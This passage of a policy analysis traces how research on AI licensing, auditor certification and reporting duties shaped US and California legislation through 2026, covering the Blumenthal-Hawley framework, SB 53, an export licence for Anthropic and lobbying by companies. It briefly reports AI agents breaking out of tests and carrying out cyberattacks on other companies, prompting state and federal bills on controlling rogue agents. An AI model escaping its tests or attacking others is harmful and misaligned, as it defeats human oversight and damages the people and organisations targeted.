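Licensing is the clearest example of a heavily studied proposal that legislators did not adopt. Anderljung, Smith, Hadfield, LawAI and others examined how it might work or what legal authority it would need. No American law requires a developer to get approval before it trains or releases a frontier model.

The licensing framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in 2023, two months after Anderljung's white paper, came closest to using the academic research on licensing. The white paper may have influenced the framework, but in May of that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Blumenthal's subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Several of the people who wrote the white paper also worked for AI companies, so academic research and company advocacy were not separate influences. By 2025, the senators had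 replaced the licence with compulsory participation in a testing programme.

The Commerce Department did require Anthropic to obtain a licence in June 2026, but only an export licence for access by foreigners. That requirement came from a different body of law and included no general safety test that other developers could prepare for.

Legislators have been more willing to license auditors than developers. The FRONTIER Act would license auditors, SB 813 provides for certifying them, and California's new recommendations would let the state revoke their licences. Legislators have also adopted duties that Anderljung and colleagues proposed alongside licensing, such as reporting to the government. Anderljung and colleagues warned in their white paper that licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023, so legislators who declined to adopt it were not quite rejecting the research. Still,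 licensing has made less progress than the amount written about it would suggest.

### Public incidents, company lobbying and government lawyers

Recent incidents explain the timing of California's new proposals better than any legal analysis does. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that some of the measures Newsom asked about, including a kill switch, were in a bill he vetoed two years earlier. The legal arguments for those measures had not changed much since then, but AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other companies, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that the technology could kill everyone. In his order, Newsom cited the cyberattacks and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI. He may also run for president in 2028, which gives him a reason to act where Trump has not.

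Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the Hugging Face breach when they announced their Stop Rogue AI Act in September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their bill would have the government's standards institute develop ways to discover and control AI agents.

In the autumn of 2026, a piece on LawAI's website argued that prosecutors should test whether federal hacking law covers attacks by AI agents. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Both were probably responding to the attacks, so the timing alone doesn't show that the piece influenced the lawsuit.

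The incidents do not explain the details of the proposals, though. A cyberattack may persuade a governor that he needs a law, but someone still has to decide what counts as an incident and who receives the report. Outside lawyers can have the most effect at that stage, especially if they have a draft ready. But government lawyers do the same work and can usually reach the decision-makers more easily. The government lawyers' knowledge is enough to explain the export letter to Anthropic.

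Company lobbying is part of the explanation. Anthropic supported SB 53, while several of the largest developers fiercely opposed SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. But companies do not always take a public position before legislators act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its support for California's new law on auditors at about the time Newsom's office announced that he had signed it. OpenAI's announcement came too late to persuade the legislature, although the company could have shared its views privately beforehand.

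Researchers' influence often can't be separated from companies' influence, because the same people move between research and industry. In 2023, Tino Cuéllar and Hadfield proposed a national registry of AI models. Cuéllar later helped lead the working group whose report shaped SB 53. By November 2026 he was Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and he welcomed the recommendations that Hadfield had helped California prepare.
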